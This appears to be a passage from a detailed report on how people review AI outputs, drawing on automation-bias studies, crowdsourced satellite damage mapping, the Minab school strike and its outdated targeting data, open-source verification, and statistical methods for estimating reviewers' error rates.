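These radiologists did not defer to the AI more than to a colleague. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that they would correct it were about twice as high if it came from the AI, mostly because they dismissed its false alarms. Telling them who had made the first reading led to more corrections. The results may differ from those of the other two studies because the researchers prepared the readers differently. Dratsch's readers began with ten correct suggestions, and Kim's saw five correct examples meant to build trust. Sossavi's received a page on the AI's accuracy and common failures.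 None of these studies compared the two kinds of briefing in one experiment, but the second is easy to copy.

Who the reviewers are also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work, whereas five of the nine that found it used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. The mammogram figures are a reason not to rely on expertise alone.

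### Anchoring on a number

Many outputs are quantities, such as the percentage of a district that is in ruins, and a reviewer can be drawn part of the way towards a wrong figure without accepting it outright. Psychologists call this anchoring. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an analyst would have said 30 per cent, sees the AI's estimate of 50 and settles on 40, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the analyst ignored the advice, and 1 means the analyst adopted it.

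In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's estimate had almost as much weight as the specialist's own earlier one. Averaging two estimates is sensible when they are independent and of similar quality, and the specialists were more accurate overall with the AI.

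The AI's estimates did harm when they were wrong. In about 7 per cent of the assisted estimates, a specialist moved from the correct side of a clinically important threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. No group repeated the task without the AI, so some of these reversals may reflect the ordinary inconsistency of people who estimate the same thing twice. When the specialists had only ten seconds per image, the reversals were no more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the correct figure.

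### When errors are rare

A good AI system makes few mistakes, so its reviewer spends most of the day confirming correct answers. People are poor at finding things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants searched for tools in cluttered images resembling airport baggage scans. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

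Research on automation suggests the same. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) notes that experts who had stopped checking a reliable system became vigilant again when its reliability varied, and recommends mixing known errors into reviewers' work.

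This makes the break-even problem worse. In Sossavi's table, the catch rate is about nine times the false alarm rate, so review would stop improving accuracy once the first reader was right about 90 per cent of the time. That assumes the reviewers' two rates stay the same when the first reader improves. If rarer errors are also harder to spot, review stops helping sooner. Sossavi's group had 95 cancers among 220 women, whereas ordinary screening finds about six per thousand, so the second readers had far more reason to stay alert than they would in a clinic.

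In one experiment on aerial images, people did not miss a larger share of targets when targets were scarce. Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024), in *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, had students look for small solar panels in two areas of the Negev desert. Both areas contained the same number of panels, but one was about 27 times as large. The students missed a similar share in each and mistook more objects for panels in the larger one. However, they knew there were panels to find, whereas a reviewer who has approved 500 correct labels in a row does not know whether any errors remain.

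### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One remedy is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. Ghanem calls this "judgement before verdict" and argues that a person who reads the AI's answer first is no longer an independent check on it.

The evidence for the remedy is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in one-off decisions, making people commit to an answer, or otherwise interrupting automatic acceptance, has reduced automation bias more reliably than giving them explanations. But three such interventions failed in a study it cites of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Thinking Twice* (2026) found that people solved more brain-teasers when they had to try alone before receiving AI help. The help was always good, so the experiment did not test whether trying first protects people from wrong answers.

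People who record their own answer first can still follow wrong AI advice. In Kahn's experiment, participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds, the image showed everything they needed, but when the AI's advice was wrong, members of the public still followed it in an estimated 18 per cent of trials and cadets from the West Point military academy in 8 per cent.

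The cadets had more experience with AI and did better in the practice rounds, and they took part three years after the public did. The researchers adjusted for several of these differences, but they cannot attribute the gap to military training alone. They report that both groups refused correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure probably includes trials in which people were already right and had nothing to change, because the number of trials analysed is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice.

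Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues found in *Who Goes First?* (2022) that medical image readers who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The extra step did not slow them down, but when they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

If judging before seeing the AI's answer makes people disagree more with right and wrong answers alike, its value depends on what happens after a disagreement. Suppose an AI labels 900 of 1,000 houses correctly. A reviewer who sees its labels from the start changes 30 per cent of the wrong ones and 3 per cent of the right ones, which makes 30 corrections and 27 new mistakes. A reviewer who judges first might change 40 per cent and 5 per cent, which makes 40 corrections and 45 new mistakes. If every disagreement overrides the AI, the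 first reviewer adds three correct labels overall and the second loses five. If every disagreement goes to someone for a closer look, judging first exposes ten more errors but requires 28 more checks.

The reviewer's ability relative to the AI also matters. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with written diagnostic cases, the AI alone scored 87 per cent and clinicians without it scored 75 per cent. Clinicians scored 85 per cent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 per cent when they formed their own first. The difference between these two orders was not statistically significant overall, although seeing the AI's opinion first gave better results on the final diagnosis and next steps. When the AI is that much better than the reviewer, having the reviewer form an opinion first may reduce accuracy somewhat. But it preserves a separate opinion, which an organisation needs to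 know where people and the AI disagree.

### Independent votes

People can give independent opinions without any AI by labelling the same image separately. Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues compared this with checking in sequence. Twelve students worked in teams of three whose members labelled alone, and the final map included any panel that at least two of them had marked. Another 12 also worked in threes, but the first student labelled the area, and the second and third corrected the labels in turn.

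The voting teams had higher precision, by about 3 percentage points for finding panels and 12 points for tracing their outlines. The two arrangements did not differ significantly in the share of panels they found, or in the F1 score, which combines that share with precision. The result is only suggestive, because each arrangement had just four teams. Manzini, Perali and colleagues cite it as showing that majority voting beat expert review, but the reviewers were fellow students.

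The researchers suggest that students checking someone else's work added doubtful marks to justify their role and hesitated to delete existing ones. This hesitation resembles the reluctance to intervene in the hurricane study. It cannot arise when voters don't see each other's marks.

Voting removed false marks more effectively than it recovered missed panels. If three people each found 80 per cent of the panels and their misses were independent, a majority vote would find 89.6 per cent. In the experiment, groups found no significantly larger share than individuals did. Misses were probably correlated again, even on this simple task, because shade and low contrast hid the same panels from everyone.

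Expertise did not help in this experiment either. The six students who had worked on professional labelling projects, for 22 months on average, did no better than the rest. Giving each of them two votes made the traced outlines less precise, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence. A simpler explanation is that two votes were enough to include an area, so anything the experienced student marked was included even if both teammates disagreed.

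### Amnesty Decoders and Tomnod

Large crowd projects divide the work into pieces small enough for untrained volunteers to do. Amnesty International has done this for two wars on its Decoders platform. In Decode Darfur, which began in 2016, volunteers searched small squares of satellite imagery for settlements in western Sudan. In a second stage, they compared images from different years for signs of destruction. By Amnesty's count, about 28,600 people searched some 326,000 square kilometres.

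Volunteers for Strike Tracker, which Amnesty launched in 2018, had the narrower task of dating the destruction of buildings in Raqqa, Syria. They were shown buildings already known to be destroyed and looked through dated satellite images to find when each one went from standing to ruined. More than 3,000 people viewed over two million image frames for about 11,000 buildings, or around 180 frames per building.

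Volunteers can judge when a building was destroyed more reliably than how badly it was damaged, because the screen shows both the rubble and the earlier intact building. But the task started from buildings that others had identified as destroyed in satellite imagery, so the volunteers could not find any that had been missed. Amnesty's researchers visited more than 200 strike sites in Raqqa, but they went to investigate civilian deaths, not to check a random sample of the volunteers' dates.

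Volunteers on Tomnod, a crowdsourcing site owned by the satellite company DigitalGlobe, tagged objects on satellite images. An algorithm called CrowdRank identified places that several people had tagged independently, and gave more weight to volunteers whose tags others tended to match. Analysts then examined the highest-ranked places, so a few professionals could cover an area that millions of people had searched.

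The search for Malaysia Airlines flight 370 in March 2014 showed that such agreement can be weak evidence. Millions of volunteers joined, and DigitalGlobe said that people had viewed every pixel at least 30 times in the early images, which covered waters near the Gulf of Thailand. Later analysis of satellite signals placed the end of the flight in the southern Indian Ocean, thousands of kilometres away. Volunteers could all mistake the same wave for wreckage, and more viewers per pixel would have made their answers more consistent but not more accurate.

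### Where to spend limited review time

A reviewer with an hour to check a map of 10,000 buildings should probably start with the totals. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Florida disaster exercise in which one data manager examined AI damage maps before they went to emergency managers. The AI marked 35.3 per cent of the road length as damaged, when about 5 per cent was expected. On one map it marked nearly 80 per cent as totally damaged.

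A reviewer can see that something has gone wrong there without inspecting individual roads. The main cause was that the road lines did not line up with the images, and realigning them would correct many labels at once. The check worked because there had been no disaster and the team knew roughly what the total should be. In a war zone, a reviewer could try the same test on a district known to be untouched.

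Totals can also look reasonable when individual labels are poor. The building labels in the same exercise scored 0.834 on a measure equivalent to accuracy when each building gets one label. Only 31 of the 320 buildings were damaged, so labelling every building undamaged would have scored about 0.9.

Manzini, Perali and colleagues advise spending more of the remaining time on lower-resolution images, where the committee changed the most labels. This is sensible if those changes were corrections, but coarse images also produce more evidence errors, and reviewers can change a blurred building's label back and forth without learning anything about the building. An organisation could first check a small batch of revisions against sharper images or site visits, and move its reviewers elsewhere if the revisions turned out to be guesses.

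A second reviewer also cannot safely skip the labels the first one approved. In the satellite data, the committee changed 20.3 per cent of the labels the first reviewer had left alone and about 23 per cent of those the first reviewer had changed. Whether the first reviewer had changed a label was therefore almost useless as a guide to where disagreement remained.

Many organisations would rather send people only the outputs for which the AI reports low confidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) offers some support for this. It found that, for checking factual statements, dividing the work between people and an AI according to the AI's confidence was more accurate than relying on either alone.

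*Beyond accuracy* shows how much the results of such a rule can depend on the set-up. A language model sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics under eight reasonable set-ups. The rule sent a label to a human if the model's score for it was below 0.99. It flagged between 0.9 and 41.0 per cent of the labels, depending on the set-up, although accuracy barely varied. Readers can also calculate from the published figures how many wrong labels, meaning those that differed from the human coders', the rule would have sent to a reviewer under each set-up.

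| Rule for sending a label to a reviewer | Share of labels sent | Share of wrong labels sent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score below 0.99, default set-up | 36.0% | about 65% |
| Score below 0.99, model reasons step by step first | 0.9% | under 2% |
| Any disagreement among the eight set-ups | 24.3% | about 48% |

In the default set-up, the rule did nearly twice as well as picking labels at random. When the model reasoned first, almost every score was close to 1 and the rule was almost useless, partly because the software sometimes took the score from a point before the final answer. An organisation that bought such a system might never learn that the rule was failing, because a short review queue suggests quality.

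Sending people only the labels the set-ups disagreed on would have avoided the scoring problem but missed about half of the wrong labels. On 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same answer and the human coders gave a different one.

The AI's confidence is least useful for finding evidence errors. If a house has a sound roof but a crushed ground floor, a good image reader should be confident that it looks intact, and a rule that prioritizes low-confidence outputs will send the reviewer to a blurrier house instead. Reviewers therefore need to spend some of their time on a random sample of the outputs the AI is sure about, preferably with access to something other than the image.

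## Outdated records and evidence from a second source

Reviewers often rely on both an image of a building and a record of what it is, and the record may have been wrong for years. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. Officials have told reporters that an American target database still listed the school as part of the naval base next door. If so, anyone who checked the target against that database would have found nothing wrong.

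### How a school stayed on a target list

The school building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard navy base, and satellite images show that a wall went up between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times (2026) also found from the images that the watchtowers near the building had gone, that it had three public entrances, and that somebody had painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reported that the school also had a website and appeared in a local business listing.

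The account of what happened inside the American military is much less certain, because most of it comes from people who spoke anonymously about an unpublished inquiry. They told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency sent data labelling the school as a military target to Central Command, which was running the war, and that officers there used the data to set the coordinates for the strike. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old targeting data against imagery, and investigators did not yet know why nobody had. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) cites two sources who also pointed to old intelligence.

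An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but no one updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input.

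Officials may have had later chances to catch the mistake. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's software for developing targets. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which officials also blamed compressed timelines.

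Military experts interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said that reviewers normally take a last look at targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who notices something odd can ask for a computer comparison of old and new images, but the experts did not know whether anyone had done so in this case. It is also unclear whether Central Command used "target vetting", an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official quoted in the Los Angeles Times report considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign.

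One early account suggests a different mistake. A source told The Washington Post (2026) that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. A second source said an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but did not know whether the military had hit the school by mistake or had taken it for the depot. If the missile was meant for another building, correcting the school's entry might not have prevented the strike on the school.

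In 1999, a bombing target passed through several offices without anyone checking it. The CIA had used old maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting airstrike killed three people.

### The dispute over AI

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, from heise online, also reported that a chatbot such as Claude, Anthropic's language model, had apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target.

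Later reports gave AI a larger role. Chennamkulath writes that, according to Bloomberg, the inquiry listed heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the failures. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence data and suggests targets, had recommended the school site. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials have said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets in the campaign, but that does not show what it did in Minab. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

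These accounts may be compatible. Maven could have recommended the site because people had entered it in the database as a naval facility and never corrected the entry. The recommendation would then be an evidence error. An officer who checked the recommendation against the same database would have found that they agreed, but only because Maven's information came from there.

AI could still have made the error harder to catch by leaving reviewers less time for each target. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

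### Which checks would have worked

The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery used was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, at least two years after the wall went up, and Reuters found that the coloured walls were visible from space by 2018. A careful reader could therefore probably have seen in the image that something had changed. That would make the mistake a reading error for anyone who opened the image, though it was an evidence error for a reviewer who saw only the database entry.

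The missiles also hit a clinic on the site. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) dates the wall between the clinic and the base to 2022 or 2023. An image from 2019 could not have shown that wall, so a reviewer would have needed a newer image.

The table assumes that the school's entry was wrong in the way officials describe.

| Check before the strike | Would it have exposed the school? |
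|---|---|
| A second officer or a lawyer rereads the entry | No, the entry described a military site |
| An AI system assesses the target from the same database | No, for the same reason |
| Software compares the strike coordinates with the entry | No, they would match |
| Software warns that the entry is old | Only if somebody then looked for newer evidence |
| An analyst studies a recent, sharp satellite image | Very probably |
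| Software looks up the site in public maps and listings | Probably, if it covered the listing that Reuters found |
| The database displays the analyst's 2019 note | Probably, if a reviewer read it |

The first three checks are worth keeping because they can catch a typing error or a target that breaks the rules as described. But only the last three add evidence that wasn't already in the entry.

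Looking up every target in public maps need not take long. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days. If the software had flagged 5 per cent of 3,000 targets, and an analyst had spent 20 minutes on each of those 150, the work would have taken 50 hours, or about a day for a small team.

Public maps also contain errors, and an enemy could protect a base by adding a fictitious school to one. A match should therefore lead to a closer look, not automatically remove the target. A map that shows no school is weak evidence that none exists, especially in a poor district where few businesses or institutions are online.

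### What has changed since

Few reforms have been made public. The Decoder reports that targeting experts hope for automatic checks against services such as Google Maps, but does not report that any are in use. It also reports that the Pentagon has announced an initiative on agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Such systems would repeat the Minab error if they relied on the same entries. The replacement for the target database, which could reduce the manual work, is years behind schedule.

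Staffing may be just as hard to fix. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017, he could barely find people to fill the posts.

The inquiry began in March and included interviews with service members, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In May, Admiral Bradley Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that it was nearly finished. He acknowledged that the school strike "correlated with a US strike" but still described the site as an active Revolutionary Guard base. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report that in July members of Congress called for the release of the findings. In October, Crust News'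 *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would publish nothing before the 3 November elections. As of 23 October, the findings were still unpublished and the administration had not formally accepted responsibility.

### Checking a claim about a closed place

Much of what is known about Minab comes from open-source investigators, who work from public images, videos and records. They usually begin by geolocating a video, which means working out where the camera was. To do this, they match fixed features such as towers, walls and road junctions to a satellite image. If a water tower stands directly in front of a minaret in the video, the camera was somewhere on the line through both. A second pair of aligned objects gives another line, and the camera was where the two lines cross.

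The next step is to establish the date. If a satellite image shows a building intact and a later one shows it in ruins, the building was destroyed between the dates of the two images. Weather can rule out some of the days in between, since a video of a dry street under a clear sky cannot come from a day of steady rain. It seldom proves which day is right, because many days have similar weather.

Shadows can narrow down the hour. The length of a shadow on level ground is

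shadow length = height of object / tan(elevation of the sun)

The direction of a shadow is often more useful, because an investigator can measure it without knowing the height of the object that cast it. In Minab, the regional governor put the strike at 10:45 a.m., according to Amnesty International (2026). A teacher who survived put it at about 11:16, and the mother of one victim said that the school telephoned her at 11:08, before the missile struck. A vertical post in Minab would have cast a shadow about 28 degrees west of north at 10:45 that day and about 15 degrees west of north at 11:20, according to standard formulas for the sun's position. Either a clear shadow in footage of the first explosion or the mother's phone records would be enough to choose between the earlier and later times.

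Shadows are less helpful for establishing the date. The sun follows almost the same path over Minab in mid-October as in late February, so an old video could have very similar shadows. Investigators therefore also search online for earlier copies.

### Who hit the school?

Within two days of the Minab strike, people were claiming that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had bombed the school. New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026) rejected that claim. President Trump also blamed Iran a week after the strike, saying that its munitions were inaccurate.

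Satellite images that NPR obtained from the company Planet showed several clean strike points, at the school, the clinic and buildings across the base. A stray Iranian missile would most likely have left one impact in a random place. Human Rights Watch (2026) also concluded that the attackers had used highly accurate guided weapons.

More evidence came from a video released by Mehr, a semi-official Iranian news agency. The investigative group Bellingcat geolocated it to Minab and identified the missile in it as a Tomahawk, a type that neither Iran nor Israel is known to have. The video shows the missile hitting the base, with smoke already rising from the area of the school. It doesn't show what hit the school, and one analyst Reuters consulted could not rule out a previously unknown kind of missile. Munitions experts later identified Tomahawk parts in photographs of wreckage that Iranian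 sources said came from the school.

Iranian media had an interest in blaming the United States, and somebody could have moved the wreckage before photographing it. But Iranian media did not control Planet's satellites or the map of American strikes that the Pentagon displayed on 4 March, on which Reuters found a marker at Minab. Evidence from two opponents and a commercial company is unlikely to be wrong in the same way by accident, so American responsibility is very probable even without the inquiry's report.

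None of this evidence shows why the strike happened. A satellite image can show that the school had its own wall and entrances, but information about how a database described the school and who read the entry still has to come from officials.

The same approach works for maps of whole districts. In GIJN's *Mapping Conflict*, an interview from the first months of the Gaza war, Scher and Van Den Hoek say they also checked their radar maps against geolocated videos and reports of fighting. They learned from reports on the ground that tents had caused some of their false alarms.

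### When several sources are really one

Agreement between sources is much weaker evidence if they copied one another. Suppose a news report is four times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false, and the claim starts at even odds. Three independent reports raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 98 per cent. If the second and third outlets merely repeated the first, the three reports raise the odds only to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

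In one of several examples from coverage of Minab, The Decoder credits the account of the 2019 note to the Los Angeles Times but says the Defense Intelligence Agency was responding to questions from Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times had probably reprinted a Bloomberg article. If so, anyone who counted both outlets as sources for the note would have counted one investigation twice.

The March reports of outdated data are harder to judge. Several news organisations each cited unnamed officials, but those officials may have been the same people, or may have read the same preliminary findings. A mistake in the findings would then have appeared in every report. NPR's three "independent experts" were not fully independent of one another, because all three judged the same satellite images and two of them, Scher and Van Den Hoek, work in the same laboratory.

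Death tolls spread in the same way. News outlets around the world repeated figures of 165 to 175 from Iranian state media and officials. On 9 April, the local prosecutor reduced the official total from 168 to 156. In July, The New Arab still cited state media reports that 168 children and 14 teachers had been killed, perhaps because someone had mistaken the old total for the number of children.

Airwars looked for independent evidence of each person's death instead of copying the total. It initially matched 152 of the prosecutor's 156 names and left names with only one source out of its minimum count. That count later rose to 157 as more information arrived. Checking each name takes far longer than quoting a total and can introduce new mistakes. The list contains two nearly identical names, one for an eight-year-old boy and one for a boy of unknown age. They may be two children, or one child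 whose name two sources spelled differently.

### Fewer images, and fake ones

Second sources of this kind have become harder to obtain. Planet, whose images NPR used in March, has since told customers it is restricting access at the US government's request. Abdel-Ghani (2026) reports this in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, citing a New York Times opinion video. Vantor, another American company, had already introduced similar limits, which it attributed to its own policies. The restrictions cover wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon.

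American officials fear that Iran could use commercial satellite images to find and attack US forces. That is a serious reason to delay some images, particularly those of bases. According to Columbro, the researcher Ollie Ballinger objects that Iran can still get images from Chinese satellites, while researchers lose a source they relied on. He adds that the US government is the satellite companies' main customer. Investigators who buy from two American companies may therefore lose both sources at once, when they want to check that government's account of a strike.

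Newsrooms have turned to free images from the European Union's Copernicus programme. These are often good enough for mapping destruction across a city, but a painted sports field or a new gate may not be visible when each pixel is 10 metres wide. Joseph Clark, a journalist at The Economist, cites the massacre in El Fasher, Sudan, as an event that investigators could document only with sharper commercial images. Access to the free images is not guaranteed either. In July 2026, Copernicus held back images of the Gulf of Oman for 24 hours after an American request. A day's delay may matter a great deal to rescuers but does little harm to an investigation that takes months. Withholding images altogether harms both rescuers and investigators.

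Fabricated images can also cause errors in evidence. In 2026, Google Earth introduced a tool that could generate fake satellite images, then withdrew it after criticism. Henk van Ess, a specialist in open-source research, had asked it for scenes including a nuclear plant in Iran and a hospital in Gaza with a bomb crater. Columbro reports that the tool never refused his requests.

AI-generated pictures connected with Minab are already circulating. EconoTimes used one of the ruined school in its October article and labelled it as AI-generated, but anyone who copies the picture can leave out the label. Airwars notes that Mehr shared what appeared to be AI-generated portraits of some of the dead children. Mehr also released the missile video, so it mattered that investigators matched the footage to the real town instead of relying on the agency's word.

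An investigator who doubts a satellite image can check whether its shadows fit the stated time, although a careful forger can get the shadows right. It is safer to get the same scene directly from the company that supposedly took it, or to compare the doubted image with one that another satellite took the same day. Free images may be too coarse to show a gate but can show whether a large hospital is still standing. For smaller details, investigators need the high-resolution archives that companies have begun to restrict.

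## Measuring a review's error rate without an answer key

When several people label the same images separately, statisticians can estimate each person's error rate from the pattern of agreement, without knowing the correct labels. Most of these methods assume that people make mistakes independently, but people looking at the same images often don't.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) is about estimating how often clinicians make wrong entries in a patient's record when nobody knows the right entry. In one of its examples, five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery (described in Walter and Irwig, 1988, *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*).

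The problem is circular. Anyone who knew the right answers could count each judge's errors, and anyone who knew the error rates could work out the most probable answers. The way out is to start with a guess and improve it in rounds:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as its provisional answer.
2. Use the provisional answers to draw up an error table for each judge, showing how often the judge gives each label when the answer is "destroyed" and when it is "standing". Also estimate how common each answer is.
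3. Use the error tables to calculate the probability of each answer for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with these probabilities in place of the votes, until the numbers stop changing.

Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018), in *Fast Dawid-Skene*, derive step 3 from Bayes' theorem:

P(answer is c, given the labels) ∝ p(c) × ∏ P(judge's label, given that the answer is c)

Here p(c) is the share of items with answer c, and the product runs over all the judges. Multiplying the judges' probabilities is valid only if their errors are independent given the true answer.

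Suppose an AI and two analysts, Ana and Ben, label 100 houses without seeing one another's labels. The last column shows the result of one round.

| AI | Ana | Ben | Houses | Majority vote | Probability of "destroyed" |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| destroyed | destroyed | destroyed | 19 | destroyed | over 99.9% |
| destroyed | destroyed | standing | 10 | destroyed | 98% |
| destroyed | standing | destroyed | 10 | destroyed | 98% |
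| standing | destroyed | destroyed | 1 | destroyed | 69% |
| destroyed | standing | standing | 2 | standing | 58% |
| standing | destroyed | standing | 4 | standing | 5% |
| standing | standing | destroyed | 4 | standing | 5% |
| standing | standing | standing | 50 | standing | 0.1% |

By majority vote, 40 houses are destroyed and 60 are standing. Of the 40 destroyed houses, the AI marked 39 as destroyed (97.5 per cent), and Ana and Ben marked 30 each (75 per cent). Of the 60 standing houses, the AI marked 2 as destroyed (3.3 per cent), and Ana and Ben marked 4 each (6.7 per cent).

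Now take the two houses that only the AI called destroyed. The two possible answers have these weights:

- destroyed: 0.40 × 0.975 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0244
- standing: 0.60 × 0.033 × 0.933 × 0.933 = 0.0174

The probability of "destroyed" is therefore 0.0244 / (0.0244 + 0.0174), or 58 per cent, although the majority said "standing". If Ana and Ben each miss a quarter of the destroyed houses independently, they should both miss about 2.5 of the 40, so two such houses would not be surprising.

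In the next round, the estimated share of destroyed houses that Ana and Ben find falls from 75 to 72.5 per cent, and the AI's estimated rate of wrong "destroyed" marks falls from 3.3 to 2.0 per cent. The probability for the two disputed houses rises to 75 per cent, then to 84 per cent after another round. Dawid and Skene called their procedure "slow but sure". Sinha and colleagues' version settles on the more likely answer after every round, and it converged up to about eight times faster with similar accuracy.

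An agency that treated the majority vote as the truth would have recorded two mistakes by the AI here and given Ana and Ben credit for catching them. But the calculation favours the AI only because it assumes Ana and Ben make mistakes independently. If the AI had mistaken two shadows for rubble, the table would look the same.

### What three X-ray readers could reveal

Walter and Irwig applied the same model to three radiologists who had separately checked the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lung lining. All three saw it in 34 men, and none saw it in 1,513. When the majority reading was treated as correct, the radiologists missed 15, 25 and 16 per cent of cases. The model's estimates were higher, at 24, 36 and 25 per cent, because the majority reading is wrong whenever two radiologists miss the same case.

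The new figures were imprecise because only about 5 per cent of the men had the condition. An approximate 95 per cent interval for the first reader's miss rate runs from 2 to 45 per cent. Walter and Irwig also note that the results are consistent with correlated errors between the first and third readers.

The data could not settle that question. Three readers can give eight combinations of answers, but because the total is fixed, only seven of the counts are independent. The model also has seven unknowns: two error rates for each reader and the share of men with the condition. A fourth reader would give 15 independent counts for nine unknowns, leaving six counts to test how well the model fits.

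### Dawid–Skene on AI models

Researchers now use the method on AI systems. *BayesPath* (2026) treats an AI pathology reader's answers about different views of a slide as repeated votes. Without labels, it recovered the reader's main confusions, such as mistaking heart tissue for muscle. The votes alone aren't enough to tell which estimated category is heart and which is muscle, so the system starts from an initial scan of the slide. In the houses example, the majority vote provides the starting point.

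*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined the labels of two language models, starting from 400 labels that people had checked. Two models do not produce enough counts to determine all the unknowns, so the result must depend partly on those 400 labels and on the study's prior assumption that the models were usually right.

One model's repeated answers to the same question are unlikely to be independent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) presents a method that allows for this correlation and, under some conditions, can estimate error rates without trusted labels. The paper warns that this method is more vulnerable to wrong assumptions about the errors than one based on a random sample of trusted labels.

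A larger panel does not necessarily help. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models judge whether one sentence followed from another, and scored them against the majority of 100 human annotators. On the main dataset, a simple majority of the models was right 72.0 per cent of the time and Dawid–Skene 70.7 per cent. On three other datasets, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other. The models' errors were correlated, and all nine gave the same wrong answer on about 29 of the 1,000 main items, which no reweighting of the votes could correct.

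### The Hui–Walter model

Many organisations have only two judges, such as an AI and one analyst. In a single population, two judges produce four combinations of labels, which give only three independent counts for estimating five unknowns. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that adding a second population can provide enough counts.

Let π be the share of buildings in a town that are damaged. Judge 1 marks a share s₁ of the damaged buildings and, by mistake, a share f₁ of the intact ones. Judge 2's rates are s₂ and f₂. If the judges err independently given the truth, then

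P(both mark it) = πs₁s₂ + (1 − π)f₁f₂

P(only judge 1 marks it) = πs₁(1 − s₂) + (1 − π)f₁(1 − f₂)

P(only judge 2 marks it) = π(1 − s₁)s₂ + (1 − π)(1 − f₁)f₂

A second town adds three more equations but only one more unknown, its own share of damaged buildings, for a total of six independent equations and six unknowns. Walter and Irwig mention an application to two skin tests for tuberculosis in two populations.

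*Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* lists three conditions for the model. The prevalence must differ between the populations, each test must perform equally well in both, and the tests must be independent given the true state. Independence here means that once you know whether an animal is infected, one test's result doesn't help you predict the other's.

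All three conditions are hard to meet with damage maps. The method can perform very poorly when prevalences are similar, so two equally damaged towns are of little use. Judges may also behave differently from town to town, as the typhoon volunteers did in the Philippines. An analyst who sees the AI's mark before giving a verdict is not independent of it, so an agency cannot simply use its ordinary approval records in the equations.

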